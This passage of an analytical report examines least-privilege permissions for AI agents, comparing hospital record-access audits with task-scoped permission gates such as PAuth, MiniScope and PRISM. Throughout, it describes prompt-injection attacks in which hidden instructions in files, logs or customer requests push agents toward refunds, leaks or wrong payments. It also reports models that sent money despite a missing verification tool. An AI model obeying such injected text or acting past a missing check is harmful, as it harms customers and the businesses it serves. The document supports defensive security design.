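Norway's Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen) tested four large hospital trusts in April and May 2014. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* concluded that staff had access beyond what their work required. The trusts' own principles called for assessing what each person needed, but managers assigned standard roles and seldom assessed individual needs. None of the trusts had a routine for ending access when staff changed departments, and some staff had access they didn't know about.

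At St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, physiotherapists, nutritionists and pharmacists working in physical health care could routinely open psychiatric records. At the University Hospital of North Norway, midwives had access across several hospitals because all the sites formally belonged to one department. On-call doctors there received an additional role that gave them access across departments, much like the second roles at Dresdner Bank.

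To open a record under an exception, staff chose from a list of reasons that they said didn't match their work, or typed their own, and every system accepted any word or single character. In North Norway, one person's exception also opened the record to other staff for 24 hours, including people with no part in the patient's care. All four trusts had procedures for routine log checks, but none did the checks on its own initiative. Riksrevisjonen thought that if a trust discovered snooping, it would be largely by chance.

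The health ministry accepted the recommendations but pointed out that care had become more specialised and that patients with several conditions need care from many staff, sometimes in both physical and mental health. These are fair reasons for giving staff broad access, but not for failing to check how they use it. The ministry itself regarded good logging and working controls as a precondition for such access.

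Software can make the checking more manageable. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital that ended in 2012, a program checked 7.3 million record views against suspicious patterns. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and managers followed up 29 of those. The number of snoopers the program missed is unknown. *FHIR AuditEvent* (Grimnes, Elde and Husevåg, 2022) reports that the health region that includes Oslo had a project for statistical log analysis by August 2022.

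### Access that follows the patient

Norway handled the exceptions by tying access to decisions about care, an approach that *Fact sheet 14 Access control* calls decision-based access control. No one can open a patient's record until a decision has been made to treat that patient. A person's role still determines which kinds of decision they may make or help to carry out.

Hystad retells an example from the national standard for electronic records. A surgeon registers a decision that a patient should have a check-up a year after an operation, along with the information the check-up will require. When another doctor carries out the check-up, he can open the record because the check-up was registered, and the system notes that he opened it for that purpose. This resembles a task-scoped permission, since the need for access comes from one piece of work and not from the doctor's job as a whole.

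Much of this happens automatically in DIPS, the record system that most Norwegian hospitals were using or adopting by 2014. It treats a planned appointment, a referral or a place on the operating list as a decision that justifies access. If none applies, the user has to choose an explicit reason, such as a call from the patient's relatives, and the system logs it separately.

Sørlandet Hospital introduced the new method in 2012, but the software couldn't follow the care process for every group of staff, and users complained that stating reasons was cumbersome. In response, the hospital granted wider normal access than it had originally wanted. Hystad surveyed users and administrators and concluded that staff still often needed exceptions and that nobody reviewed the logs systematically.

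Sørlandet's response shows why a low exception rate isn't enough evidence that roles are well designed. A hospital could reduce the rate to zero by letting everyone read everything, so the rate is useful only alongside a measure of excess permissions, such as the share of permissions that staff never use.

### Exceptions for an agent

Hospitals probably need more exceptions than the retailer would. Hystad notes that most safety-critical systems refuse access by default when in doubt, but healthcare systems allow it because a patient can die if a record is missing. A customer who waits an hour for a kettle refund loses only time. The retailer can therefore hold most unusual requests for a supervisor, as it does with large refunds, and allow the few that can't wait and review them afterward, as hospitals do.

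The reviewer could still receive too many requests to read. If the agent handles 2,000 cases a day and asks for an exception in 17% of them, a supervisor who spends two minutes on each of the 340 requests would need more than 11 hours to read them all. If the agent asked in 1% of cases, she would need 40 minutes.

The reasons are a harder problem, because an agent would write a fluent and relevant sentence every time. Producing it takes the agent almost no effort, so the sentence is weak evidence that the need is real. Hospital staff could get past the reason field with a single keystroke, but an auditor can at least see that a lone full stop explains nothing. The payment system should rely on evidence it can check, such as a courier's report of damage.

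That evidence must also come from somewhere the agent can't write to. Norway's record standard calls for reports that can expose staff who register a fictitious treatment decision to open a record. An agent that could open its own tickets and cite them as grounds for access would have the same loophole.

The retailer also can't count on the log to discourage misuse. In a survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that thinking about the log had stopped them from reading something they should have read for their job. Logging evidently affects what people do, sometimes too much. But those people have a licence and a reputation to lose, and the survey is not evidence that logging would affect an agent in the same way.

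The log would be more useful for revising the role. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in their hospital's log pointed to needs that the system could have met without exceptions. If the retailer's agent keeps asking for the delivery address on gift orders, the retailer can let it read that address for the order in question and keep the rest of the recipient's account closed. The retailer can also test the change by running the agent on old cases with and without the permission and seeing which ones fail, which a hospital could not do with its nurses.

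## A permission gate that combines department limits with task limits

Dresdner Bank's roles gave employees the same access whatever they were working on. An agent's tasks usually arrive as text, which software can read before the agent starts. Noyan built a gate that uses this text to choose an agent's permissions for each task, within a fixed limit for each department, and measured how much each part of the gate contributes.

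The gate grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The first is a role ceiling, the largest set of permissions that anyone in the department may hold. The second is a classifier, a model that predicts from the task description which permissions the task needs. The third is a short list of forbidden pairs of permissions that are dangerous together, such as reading the company database and sending requests to outside websites.

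At the online retailer, the department limit for customer service might allow reading orders, issuing refunds and sending email. If a customer only asks when a kettle will arrive, the classifier should leave refunds out of the task limit. The agent then can't issue a refund during that task, even if a malicious message contains instructions to do so.

### The test company and the scoring

Noyan tested the gate on 600 invented requests to the six departments of an invented company, TechCorp. Each request has a label listing the fewest permissions it needs, out of 15. The permissions fall into three risk tiers, with four permissions weighted 3, eight weighted 2 and three weighted 1, for a total of 31. Noyan trained the main classifier on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100.

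The labels are probably consistent with TechCorp's policy. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* reports that one step produced the requests and a separate step labelled them. On a sample of 60 that people reviewed, agreement was nearly perfect (a kappa of 0.967), although this was calculated after disagreements were resolved, which tends to raise the figure. Writing the requests also exposed gaps in the policy. At first, 46 requests needed something that their department's ceiling ruled out. Revising the policy and the requests together reduced this to 3, though the later evaluation counts 5. A real company could also check its ceilings against past cases.

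Let $A$ be all 15 permissions, $N$ the ones a task needs and $G$ the ones the gate grants. Noyan counts a task as over-granted if $G$ contains anything outside $N$, and as under-granted if $N$ contains anything missing from $G$. One task can be both. If $w$ is the total weight of a set of permissions, the share of weighted exposure that the gate removes is

$$\frac{w(A) - w(G)}{w(A)} = 1 - \frac{w(G)}{31}$$

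Suppose a refund needs one permission of weight 3 and one of weight 2. A gate that grants exactly those two removes $1 - 5/31$, or 83.9%, of the exposure. If the gate instead withholds the permission of weight 2 and grants an unnecessary one of weight 1, it removes $1 - 4/31$, or 87.1%. The score rises even though the agent can no longer finish the refund. A gate that refused everything would score 100%. Noyan acknowledges that the measure counts wrong refusals as removed exposure, and says to read it together with the under-grant rate.

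### Results for the ceilings and the classifier

TechCorp's role ceilings have an average weight of 22.35, so on their own they remove 27.9% of the exposure. Adding the classifier lowers the average weight to 4.85 and raises the share removed to 84.4%. The classifier alone removes 84.2%. The extra 0.2 points came from two tasks in which the ceiling blocked a permission the task needed.

The figure for ceilings depends as much on TechCorp as on roles. Engineering's ceiling has a weight of 26 out of 31, so it removes only 16% of the exposure, while Legal and Compliance's has a weight of 16 and removes 48%. Both percentages are relative to an agent that holds every permission in the company. An agent that already has a role is a fairer starting point, and for that agent the classifier still removes 78.3% of what the ceiling leaves, which is a large gain.

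Noyan compared two main classifiers. RoBERTa-large is a small language model with 355 million parameters, which Noyan trained for this purpose in about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic. Its prompt included the list of permissions and six worked examples. At the setting Noyan used to compare them, RoBERTa over-granted on 23% of tasks and under-granted on 21%, while Haiku over-granted on 42% and under-granted on 11%.

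Each classifier gives every permission a confidence score, and the gate grants the permission if the score passes a threshold. The thresholds can be higher for riskier permissions. Before running the experiments, Noyan decided that the gate should be deployed only if it under-grants on fewer than 10% of tasks and has a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions.

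| Thresholds, riskiest tier first | RoBERTa under-grants | RoBERTa precision | Haiku under-grants | Haiku precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 27% | 0.941 | 22% | 0.895 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 21% | 0.915 | 14% | 0.865 |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 21% | 0.897 | 11% | 0.842 |
| 0.5 for all | 22% | 0.898 | 11% | 0.848 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 18% | 0.885 | 11% | 0.816 |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 16% | 0.832 | 10% | 0.697 |

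None of the twelve combinations meets the standard. RoBERTa is precise enough at its two strictest settings, but at those settings it withholds something necessary from at least a fifth of tasks. Haiku comes within one task of the under-grant limit at its loosest setting, but its precision there is far too low.

Noyan recommends the 0.8/0.6/0.4 setting for RoBERTa, which produced the 84.4%. After the ceilings' two errors, the gate under-grants on 23% of tasks. At the retailer, even 17% would be too many for one supervisor to review. Noyan argues that under-grants are the safer mistake because they give an attacker nothing. That is true of a single task, but managers at Sørlandet Hospital widened access for everyone because narrow access was inconvenient.

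Noyan blames most of the remaining errors on the list of permissions. Permission to read the database accounts for a quarter of all over-grants and, because of its high weight, for 34% of the excess exposure. The same label covers harmless and sensitive records, so no classifier could grant one without the other. In a trial, Noyan used a fixed list of approved cases instead of RoBERTa to decide when to permit external email. Precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940 and under-grants fell from 21% to 18%. The retailer's handwritten table avoids some of the problems with broad labels by attaching an object and a limit to each operation.

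But the list can't explain everything, because both classifiers used the same one. Haiku at 0.8/0.6/0.4 under-grants less often than RoBERTa at its loosest setting and also leaves slightly less excess exposure. A better model than Haiku 4.5, which dates from October 2025, would probably help.

### Why the forbidden combinations added little

Noyan wrote three rules by hand from TechCorp's policy. Under the first two, if an agent can read the database, the gate blocks it from sending web requests and from emailing outsiders. Under the third, if an agent can read an uploaded file, the gate blocks it from sending web requests. The rules are meant to keep agents from leaking private data, perhaps on instructions hidden in the file. They exempt departments whose ordinary work requires both permissions, so Finance may read the database and email its auditors.

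With RoBERTa in place, the rules did not take effect at any of the six settings, because the classifier had already narrowed each task's permissions so far that no forbidden pair remained. When Noyan removed the exemptions, the database rules took effect on 7 of the 100 test tasks, and in 6 of those they took away a permission the task needed.

Noyan then tested the rules without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it. The rules reduced the ceilings of Engineering, Data and Analytics, and Security by 11.5% to 13.6%, and left the other three departments unchanged. They also blocked 6% of Engineering's legitimate tasks, 22% of Security's and 31% of Data and Analytics'. Almost none of the blocked tasks used both halves of a pair. For example, because every department may read uploaded files, the rule about files blocked web requests by Data and Analytics even in tasks that involved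 no file.

The gate wrongly blocks some tasks because it checks what the agent could do before the agent has done anything. Noyan proposes monitoring the agent as it works and blocking one half of a pair only after the agent has used the other. By Noyan's count, this would allow 56 of the 57 wrongly blocked tasks, but nobody has tested it.

*The Agent Access Model*, by Silverlock, describes a similar mechanism for the network company Cloudflare, in which an agent loses permissions as it reads sensitive data and can't regain them during the task. In the example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team. It is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. When the report arrives, the software that runs the agent's tools withholds it from the agent until the routes to the processor and its support desk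 have closed. If a note hidden in a ledger then tells the agent to send the full account history to the support desk, the agent no longer has a way to send it.

This suits the retailer better than a fixed ban on pairs, since its agent must both read orders and email customers. Once the agent has opened a customer's order, the rule could allow it to email only that customer. Silverlock describes a design but gives no measurements, and it warns that broad rules of this kind will block harmless actions along with harmful ones.

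### What the exposure figure leaves out

Based on Noyan's figures, even a perfect gate would remove at most about 86% of TechCorp's exposure. The classifier alone leaves permissions with an average weight of 4.89 out of 31, of which only 0.53 is unnecessary, so the tasks require at least 4.36. The gate's 84.4% reduction is therefore close to the maximum, but more than a fifth of its tasks lack a permission they require. Two gates with almost the same reduction could differ greatly in how many tasks they leave without required permissions.

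The test was small and fairly easy. With 100 tasks, an under-grant rate of 21% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The same six departments appear in the training and test requests, so RoBERTa may partly have memorised what each department usually needs, and it might do worse on a seventh. A language model judged what each request needs, and those judgements are the labels. No agent carried out the requests, so an experiment that took tools away from an agent might show that some labels are wrong.

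All 600 requests are also honest. Noyan accepts that an attacker who can influence the task description can make the classifier grant too much. The retailer is exposed to this because its customers write the descriptions. Someone could ask for a refund on a kettle and add that the agent will need the full customer list to check the claim. The ceiling would still withhold the list, because it doesn't depend on what the customer writes. In discussing the forbidden combinations, Noyan argues that a safeguard meant for failures should be tested with the other safeguards switched off. The same argument applies to the ceilings, which look almost useless when nobody is trying to fool the classifier.

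Removing tools may not stop many attacks, either. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, built a system that chooses an agent's tools according to the type of task. For tasks that only required summarising, it removed 73% of the agent's tools. They also ran AgentDojo, a standard test that hides malicious instructions in the emails and files an agent reads. Across 949 attempts, the attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without the system and 88.9% with it. Sidik and Rokach explain that the attacks arrive through the results of tool calls, whereas their system controls the calls. Another likely reason is that an attack can often use the tools the task needs. An agent asked to pay a bill needs a payment tool, and a hidden instruction can change the account number.

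### PAuth: checking each call against the request

To stop that attack, a gate has to check the account number as well as the tool. Most web services don't do this. They use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account elsewhere, and an OAuth permission typically covers a whole kind of action, such as making transfers. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called PAuth that works out from the user's request exactly which calls should follow.

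Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the card balance is over $1,000. She signs the instruction, and it goes to both banks. At Chase, a language model turns it into a short program, and ordinary software extracts the one transfer that Chase should expect. Chase should accept a payment of $b/4$ to her Citi account if $b > 1000$, where $b$ is the balance that Citi reports.

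The agent asks Citi for the balance, and Citi replies with $1,200 and a digital signature, so the agent can't alter the figure. Chase checks the signature, calculates $300 and allows that payment. If the agent tries to pay $301 or pay somebody else, Chase asks the user whether she meant it.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them, for instance by changing the recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth queried all 634 calls. With the tasks' original wording, it let 71 of the 100 run without a query. All 100 did so only after the researchers rewrote some of them to spell out every detail. One of these had asked the agent to update next month's rent payment without giving the amount.

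These results are strong, but the conditions were favourable. PAuth assumes that users read their requests carefully before signing and that every bank or shop involved can run a language model that translates them correctly. The four models the researchers tried made no mistakes, but the tasks were mostly clear and complete, and real requests are often vaguer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a manipulated request may include more than the user intended, and that evaluations should measure wrong refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

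The larger difficulty for the retailer is that PAuth checks whether the agent does what the user asked, and a customer can clearly ask for a $400 refund on a $40 kettle. Sharma and colleagues treat an organisation's standing limits as a separate layer that PAuth doesn't replace. In their example, a company may cap an agent's payments at $500, but the cap doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. The retailer needs both kinds of limit. Its own policy would set how much can be refunded, and a check like PAuth's would make sure that the agent refunds the right item at the right price.

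### MiniScope: the smallest set of permissions for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) keeps OAuth's broad permissions and looks for the smallest set that is sufficient. The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then works out which permissions, or scopes, the plan requires and asks the user to approve any that the agent doesn't already have.

The calculation is harder than it sounds because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy of scopes. MiniScope treats the choice as an optimisation problem. Let $x_v$ be 1 if it selects scope $v$ and 0 if not, and let $c_v$ be the number of operations that the scope allows. MiniScope minimises

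$$\sum_v c_v x_v$$

on the condition that at least one selected scope allows each call in the plan.

Suppose a plan has two calls. One scope allows the first call and two other operations, and another allows the second call and three others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would give a total of $3 + 4 = 7$ operations. If a third scope allows both calls and three other operations, its total is 5, so MiniScope chooses it.

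If the third scope allowed seven operations, the two answers would tie. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the smallest set is unique. The answers could tie even if one allowed deleting events and the other only reading them, because counting operations gives both the same weight. MiniScope would accept other weights, so the retailer could use risk weights like Noyan's.

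Zhu and colleagues tested the system on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. It made tasks take 1% to 6% longer. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the best answer 70% to 83% of the time, and open-source models 20% to 34%. They also examined the connections that ChatGPT and Claude offer to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's connection to Gmail, for example, was advertised as read-only but requested permissions that also allowed changing and deleting messages.

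MiniScope finds the minimum permissions for a plan, which aren't necessarily the minimum for the task. If a hidden instruction adds "delete this email" to the plan, MiniScope will correctly list delete permission as required, and the user then has to notice that the request is odd. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope prompted the user for approval on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. It also can't detect an attack that stays within the scopes the user has already approved, such as sending an email to the wrong person. At the retailer, the person talking to the agent is a customer, who shouldn't be approving the shop's permissions.

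### Should the role remain as an outer limit?

Several recent proposals would tie an agent's permissions to its current task and give it few or none between tasks. Guidance from the May 2026 meeting in Singapore advises developers to do this rather than attach permissions to an agent's lasting identity. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, argue that permissions shouldn't last even for a whole session. In Silverlock's model, an agent's credentials expire when its task ends. The main argument for this approach, which Noyan's results support, is that any one task needs few of the permissions a role allows, and an attacker could use the rest.

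In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) go further by proposing to change an agent's tools at every step. An agent that has to add up some costs and then email the total would have only a calculator until it had finished the sum. They would also keep roles, because limits on each step don't set an overall limit on what the agent may do.

The two sides are closer than they seem. In Silverlock's model, a person defines a template for each kind of task in advance, and the system gives the agent only the permissions allowed by both the template and the authority of whoever started the task. That authority is a standing limit, much like a role ceiling. Zheng and colleagues don't want any single source to define an agent's permissions, because a user's request deserves more trust than text the agent found in a document.

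The main remaining dispute is whether an agent should hold any permissions between tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse and temporary ones for anything critical. The retailer's agent could then always read the product pages, but could issue refunds only while handling an open complaint.

The agent must also be unable to change the outer limit. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent loads the role it needs from a catalogue, and the system blocks any tool outside the roles it has loaded. The agent can load a second role if the conversation changes subject, so the actual outer limit is the whole catalogue. If the retailer put "service clerk" and "supervisor" in the same catalogue, its agent could again approve its own refunds.

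## Finding the tools a task needs by taking tools away

No one tested the judgements behind Noyan's labels by running an agent. The retailer could test such a judgement by giving its agent a complaint about a cracked kettle, taking away the refund tool and seeing whether the agent still resolves the complaint. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs experiments like this and uses the results to design roles for agents.

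### Measuring necessity

PRISM treats a tool as necessary for a task if the agent succeeds less often without it when everything else stays the same. Let $t$ be the tool, $\tau$ the task and $S$ the agent's other tools, and let $Y = 1$ mean that the agent succeeds. The necessity of the tool is

$$N(t \mid \tau, S) = \Pr[Y=1 \mid do(S \cup \{t\}), \tau] - \Pr[Y=1 \mid do(S), \tau]$$

The notation $do(\ldots)$ means that the experimenter fixes which tools are available, instead of watching which ones the agent happens to use.

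Suppose the retailer's agent resolves the kettle complaint in 94 of 100 runs with all its tools, and in 3 of 100 without the refund tool. The refund tool's necessity is then $0.94 - 0.03 = 0.91$. If the agent succeeds in 93 of 100 runs without the code tool, the code tool's necessity is 0.01, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Counting how often an agent uses each tool can give a very different answer about which tools a task needs. Luo and colleagues describe an operations assistant with 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk, meaning they can do something irreversible or send data outside. One of its regular tasks was to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. The agent used a command-line terminal to search the logs in 31% of runs, so a frequency-based method would keep the terminal. When the researchers removed it, the agent read copies of the logs in cloud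 storage and succeeded about as often as before. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut the success rate from 0.93 to 0.05, and removing the tool that creates bug reports cut it to 0.08.

The resulting role left out the terminal, which can run almost any command. An attacker who hid instructions in a log could reach only one high-risk tool, the one that creates bug reports. (It is odd that the terminal couldn't replace the file reader, since the agent had used it to search logs.)

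### From experiments to roles

The agent works in a sandbox that PRISM resets to the same data before every run. Since 47 tools can form about 140 trillion sets, too many to try, PRISM trains a model to predict the agent's success from the task description and the available tools. PRISM chooses each new run to improve the model's predictions as much as possible, favouring tool sets that are small, include high-risk tools or have uncertain predictions.

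PRISM next groups tasks into roles, since a separate tool set for every task would be hard for anyone to review. If $X$ is the record of a run, $Z$ its role and $Y$ its outcome, PRISM looks for roles that minimise

$$I(Z;X) - \beta I(Z;Y) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[n_Z + \rho h_Z\right]$$

Here $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another, $n_Z$ is the number of tools in the role and $h_Z$ is the number of high-risk ones. The first term favours a few broad roles over many narrow ones, the second favours roles that let their tasks succeed, and the third penalises every tool, with an extra penalty for high-risk ones. The weights $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\rho$ set the balance between these aims.

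With too few roles, each one covers very different tasks, so it either lacks tools it needs or has too many. Adding roles helps a lot at first, then hardly at all. PRISM plots the predicted failure rate against a measure of the number of roles and picks the point where the curve bends most sharply. This gave an average of 6.7 roles.

A separate model reads the description of each new task and assigns the task to a role. When it can't decide between two roles, the agent gets only the tools that both roles include, and the user has to approve any others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions. At the retailer, a supervisor would have to give that approval. Customers could also try to word their requests so that the agent is assigned a more powerful role, just as they could try to fool Noyan's classifier.

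PRISM then adjusts each role to limit the damage from one compromised tool. It draws a link from one tool to another if the output of the first could serve as input to the second, or if a value passed between them in earlier runs. Let $H$ be the set of all high-risk tools, $m$ the tools in a role and $e$ the tool through which an attacker gets in. The attacker's reach, which Luo and colleagues call the blast radius, is

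$$BR(m,e) = \frac{|\text{Reach}(e,m) \cap H|}{|H|}$$

where $\text{Reach}(e,m)$ contains every tool in the role that the attacker can get to by following links from $e$. Suppose the retailer has five high-risk tools, and an attacker who plants instructions in a customer's photo can reach refunds and email. The blast radius is 2/5, or 40%. If the role for delivery questions leaves out refunds, it falls to 20%.

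PRISM assumes that the attacker will find the worst entry point, and looks for the tool set with the smallest blast radius from there. The set must also keep predicted success above a chosen level. PRISM gives administrators several different sets that score about equally well, because administrators may know of constraints that are missing from the software.

### How well the roles worked

Luo and colleagues evaluated PRISM on 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks: AgentDojo; τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines; and ToolEmu, which simulates risky tools. PRISM used 512 runs on each benchmark to learn which tools were necessary. The researchers compared it with other methods, including two versions of role mining and Progent, a system for which they wrote permission policies by hand.

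| Method | Tasks completed | Tools per role or session | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
| Role mining | 64.2% | 21.4 | 58.6% |
| Role mining that tolerates noisy records | 67.8% | 19.0 | 61.7% |
| Progent, with handwritten policies | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

PRISM gave agents 78.3% fewer tools than full access, and the success rate fell by only 1.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Role mining, which here inferred roles from the tools agents had called, reduced the success rate much more and left agents with twice as many tools as PRISM did. It tended to drop tools that agents needed but rarely called, and to keep high-risk tools that they called often. The removal experiments seem to explain much of PRISM's advantage. When the researchers replaced them with call frequencies and kept the rest of the system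 the same, the success rate fell to 69.5% and the blast radius rose to 31.2%.

The smaller roles also helped against real attacks. In AgentDojo's 486 attack cases, agents with full access took at least one high-risk action 58.2% of the time, compared with 6.1% under PRISM. On the same benchmark, Sidik and Rokach saw almost no benefit from removing tools, but they measured whether the attacks succeeded, so the results aren't directly comparable. PRISM's remaining failures were mostly in tasks that needed permission to change something.

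The necessity estimates are less certain than the overall results suggest. PRISM correctly predicted whether a tool set was sufficient 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing, but 81.4% when only 20% to 40% of the tools remained. PRISM's roles keep about 22% of the tools, so the lower figure is more relevant. On τ-bench, 512 runs amount to about three for each of the 165 tasks, so most of PRISM's information about any single task comes from prediction. Luo and colleagues warn that simulated tools return a narrower range of data than real ones, so a role that works in the sandbox may fail more often in use.

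The four models in the evaluation (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B) all date from 2024. Success varied little among them, but newer models may be better at working around a missing tool. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) tested 12 models from 2026 on 89 command-line tasks with restricted network access, file access and administrator rights. The restrictions blocked the standard solution to 32 of the tasks but left another route open. Agents still completed 54.5% of their attempts at those 32 tasks, down from 70.3% without the restrictions. Whether a tool is necessary therefore depends on the model as well as the task, so the retailer should repeat its experiments whenever it changes models.

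### Tools that can replace each other

Suppose the retailer's agent can look up an order either by its number or by the customer's email address. If the retailer removes the number search, the agent uses the email search, and vice versa. Each tool therefore has a necessity of about zero. A retailer that tested each tool separately and then removed every one that seemed unnecessary would remove both, and the agent couldn't find the order.

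The formula allows for this because necessity depends on $S$, the other tools. Once the email search is removed, the necessity of the number search rises to almost the full success rate. The retailer could therefore try removing tools one at a time, leaving each out if the agent can manage without it. The resulting set works, but the order of removal determines which search remains.

PRISM partly avoids the problem by learning from runs in which many tools are missing at once. It did worst on ToolEmu, completing 71.3% of tasks, where the substitutes were most complicated.

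In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked for necessary tools in another way. They ran three recent models on tasks from four benchmarks, identified the tools that appeared in every successful run, and removed them to create tasks that should be impossible. Two people checked 283 of these tasks and agreed, after discussing their differences, that 94.7% could not be done with the remaining tools. The other 15 tasks still had a usable substitute that none of the three models had relied on.

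This method is good at finding tools that have no substitute. But if one model had searched by order number and another by email address, the list would include neither search, although every agent needs one of them. The checkers also judged each group of removed tools as a whole, so their agreement doesn't show that every tool in the group was necessary.

When two tools can do the same work, testing only whether the agent succeeds can't show which one it should have. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* measured how often a similar choice arises in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% of the tasks it constructed for Microsoft's Graph service, and 3.2% of those for Google's services, had no single smallest set of permissions. Several sets were sufficient, and each allowed something the others didn't. The tasks came from the structure of the tables,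 so the figures don't show how often agents face this choice in practice.

One of the Microsoft tasks is managing application registrations. An agent can do it with one permission that covers 243 operations, 153 of which change something, or with two that together cover 297 operations, only 20 of which change something. An administrator might choose the first to limit leaks or the second to limit sabotage. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions. Leaving the choice to a model seems unwise. When six leading models were offered a mixture of minimal and larger sets, they picked a minimal one 99% of the time, but in 22.1% of decisions another option was at least as safe on all four of the paper's measures of risk and safer on at least one.

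### What counts as success

The results of a removal experiment depend on how the experimenter judges success, and a careless judgement can make useful tools look unnecessary. For example, Davidovich and colleagues ran a model 100 times on building a piece of software, with and without restrictions. Its success rate stayed at about 84%, but the restrictions almost tripled the median cost because the agent had to construct workarounds. If the retailer counted only successes, it would miss the extra cost and conclude that the agent didn't need the permissions.

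Tools that check things are at greater risk of being wrongly removed. The retailer's agent reads delivery records to judge whether a complaint is valid, but it can issue a refund without reading them. If success means that the customer got the money, removing the records won't lower the success rate, and may raise it by eliminating refusals. The experiment would then lead to the removal of the agent's only protection against false claims.

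Some agents carry on without a check. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one that they should complete and one that they should decline or ask about. In one group of pairs, the second task was missing a tool. Among the pairs where GPT-4o handled the first task properly, it openly declined or asked for help on the second only 47.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 did so every time. In another case, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noticed that a tool for verifying a bank transfer was missing and sent $500 anyway. An experimenter who checked only whether the money had arrived would have scored that as a success.

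The opposite mistake can make an unnecessary permission look essential. In one of Davidovich and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to install a software tool. The restrictions stopped it from writing to the system folders, so it installed the tool in its own workspace. The benchmark's checker looked only in the system folder and marked all 36 attempts as failures. After the researchers corrected the checker, 80.6% passed.

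A model may also have seen a public benchmark's answers during training. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 runs that they had recorded as successes despite the missing tools. In 91, the agent had answered without calling any of the tools it was supposed to need. They suspect the model had memorised the answers. The extent of the problem is unclear, because their table of such successes has the same numbers as their count of runs in which the agent merely failed to stop. The retailer can avoid memorised answers by testing on its own past cases with the customers' names and order numbers changed.

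### Rare tasks and unfamiliar roles

PRISM can identify a tool as necessary only if the tests include a task that needs it. If none of the retailer's test cases involves a thief placing orders on a customer's account, the tool for freezing accounts will have a necessity of zero in all of them. The law on essential functions covers rare duties, such as a firefighter's rescues, by considering the consequences of not requiring the worker to perform them.

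The retailer should list the emergencies that its agent must handle and reject any role that fails one of them, rather than just include a few emergencies in the tests. PRISM chooses a role's tools according to average predicted success over the role's tasks. Luo and colleagues tried settings that accepted predicted failure rates of 22% to 38%, though even agents with full access failed about a fifth of the time. A tool that only one task in 500 needs can change the average by at most 0.2 percentage points, so PRISM could drop it and still meet the target.

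New kinds of work cause a similar problem. Luo and colleagues assume that the mix of tasks stays stable, and expect success to fall and requests for approval to rise if it changes. If the shop starts selling furniture, a role built from complaints about kettles may lack the tool to arrange a collection.

The roles also don't have to match any human job. PRISM groups tasks that need similar tools, whereas a shop may group tasks that the same manager is responsible for. Answering delivery questions and tracing lost parcels both require order and delivery records, so PRISM might combine them, even if the shop assigns one to customer service and the other to the warehouse. Refunds might become a separate role, which could be safer than copying the clerk's job, for the same reason that Sterling prefers fine-grained roles. But somebody still has to own the new role and notice when it no longer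 fits, and each department may think this isn't its responsibility.

### Hiding risky tools until they are needed

Two papers from June 2026 also describe a tool as causally necessary, but don't establish this by experiment. In *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026), a person declares what information each tool requires and produces. To move a dentist's appointment, for instance, the agent uses an update tool that requires the appointment's ID, which a search tool produces. The software therefore shows the agent only the search tool at first and the update tool afterwards.

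This reduced the number of visible tools from 100 to one at each step, and used about 90% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than showing all of them. Across 102 invented tasks, agents succeeded about as often as with the best of the other causal methods. The approach also accounts for the possibility that an extra tool reduces success. PRISM's prediction model assumes this never happens, although Luo and colleagues concede that it sometimes does, because more options can confuse an agent.

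A tool can be necessary and still be dangerous to show too early. The same researchers therefore added a second condition in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026). The software shows a risky tool only if it lies on the chosen path to the goal and a trusted source has authorised its use. An agent that has to reply to an email can't see the sending tool until the system has confirmed the recipient. To choose a path, the software adds up

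$$\sum_i c_i + \lambda \sum_i r_i$$

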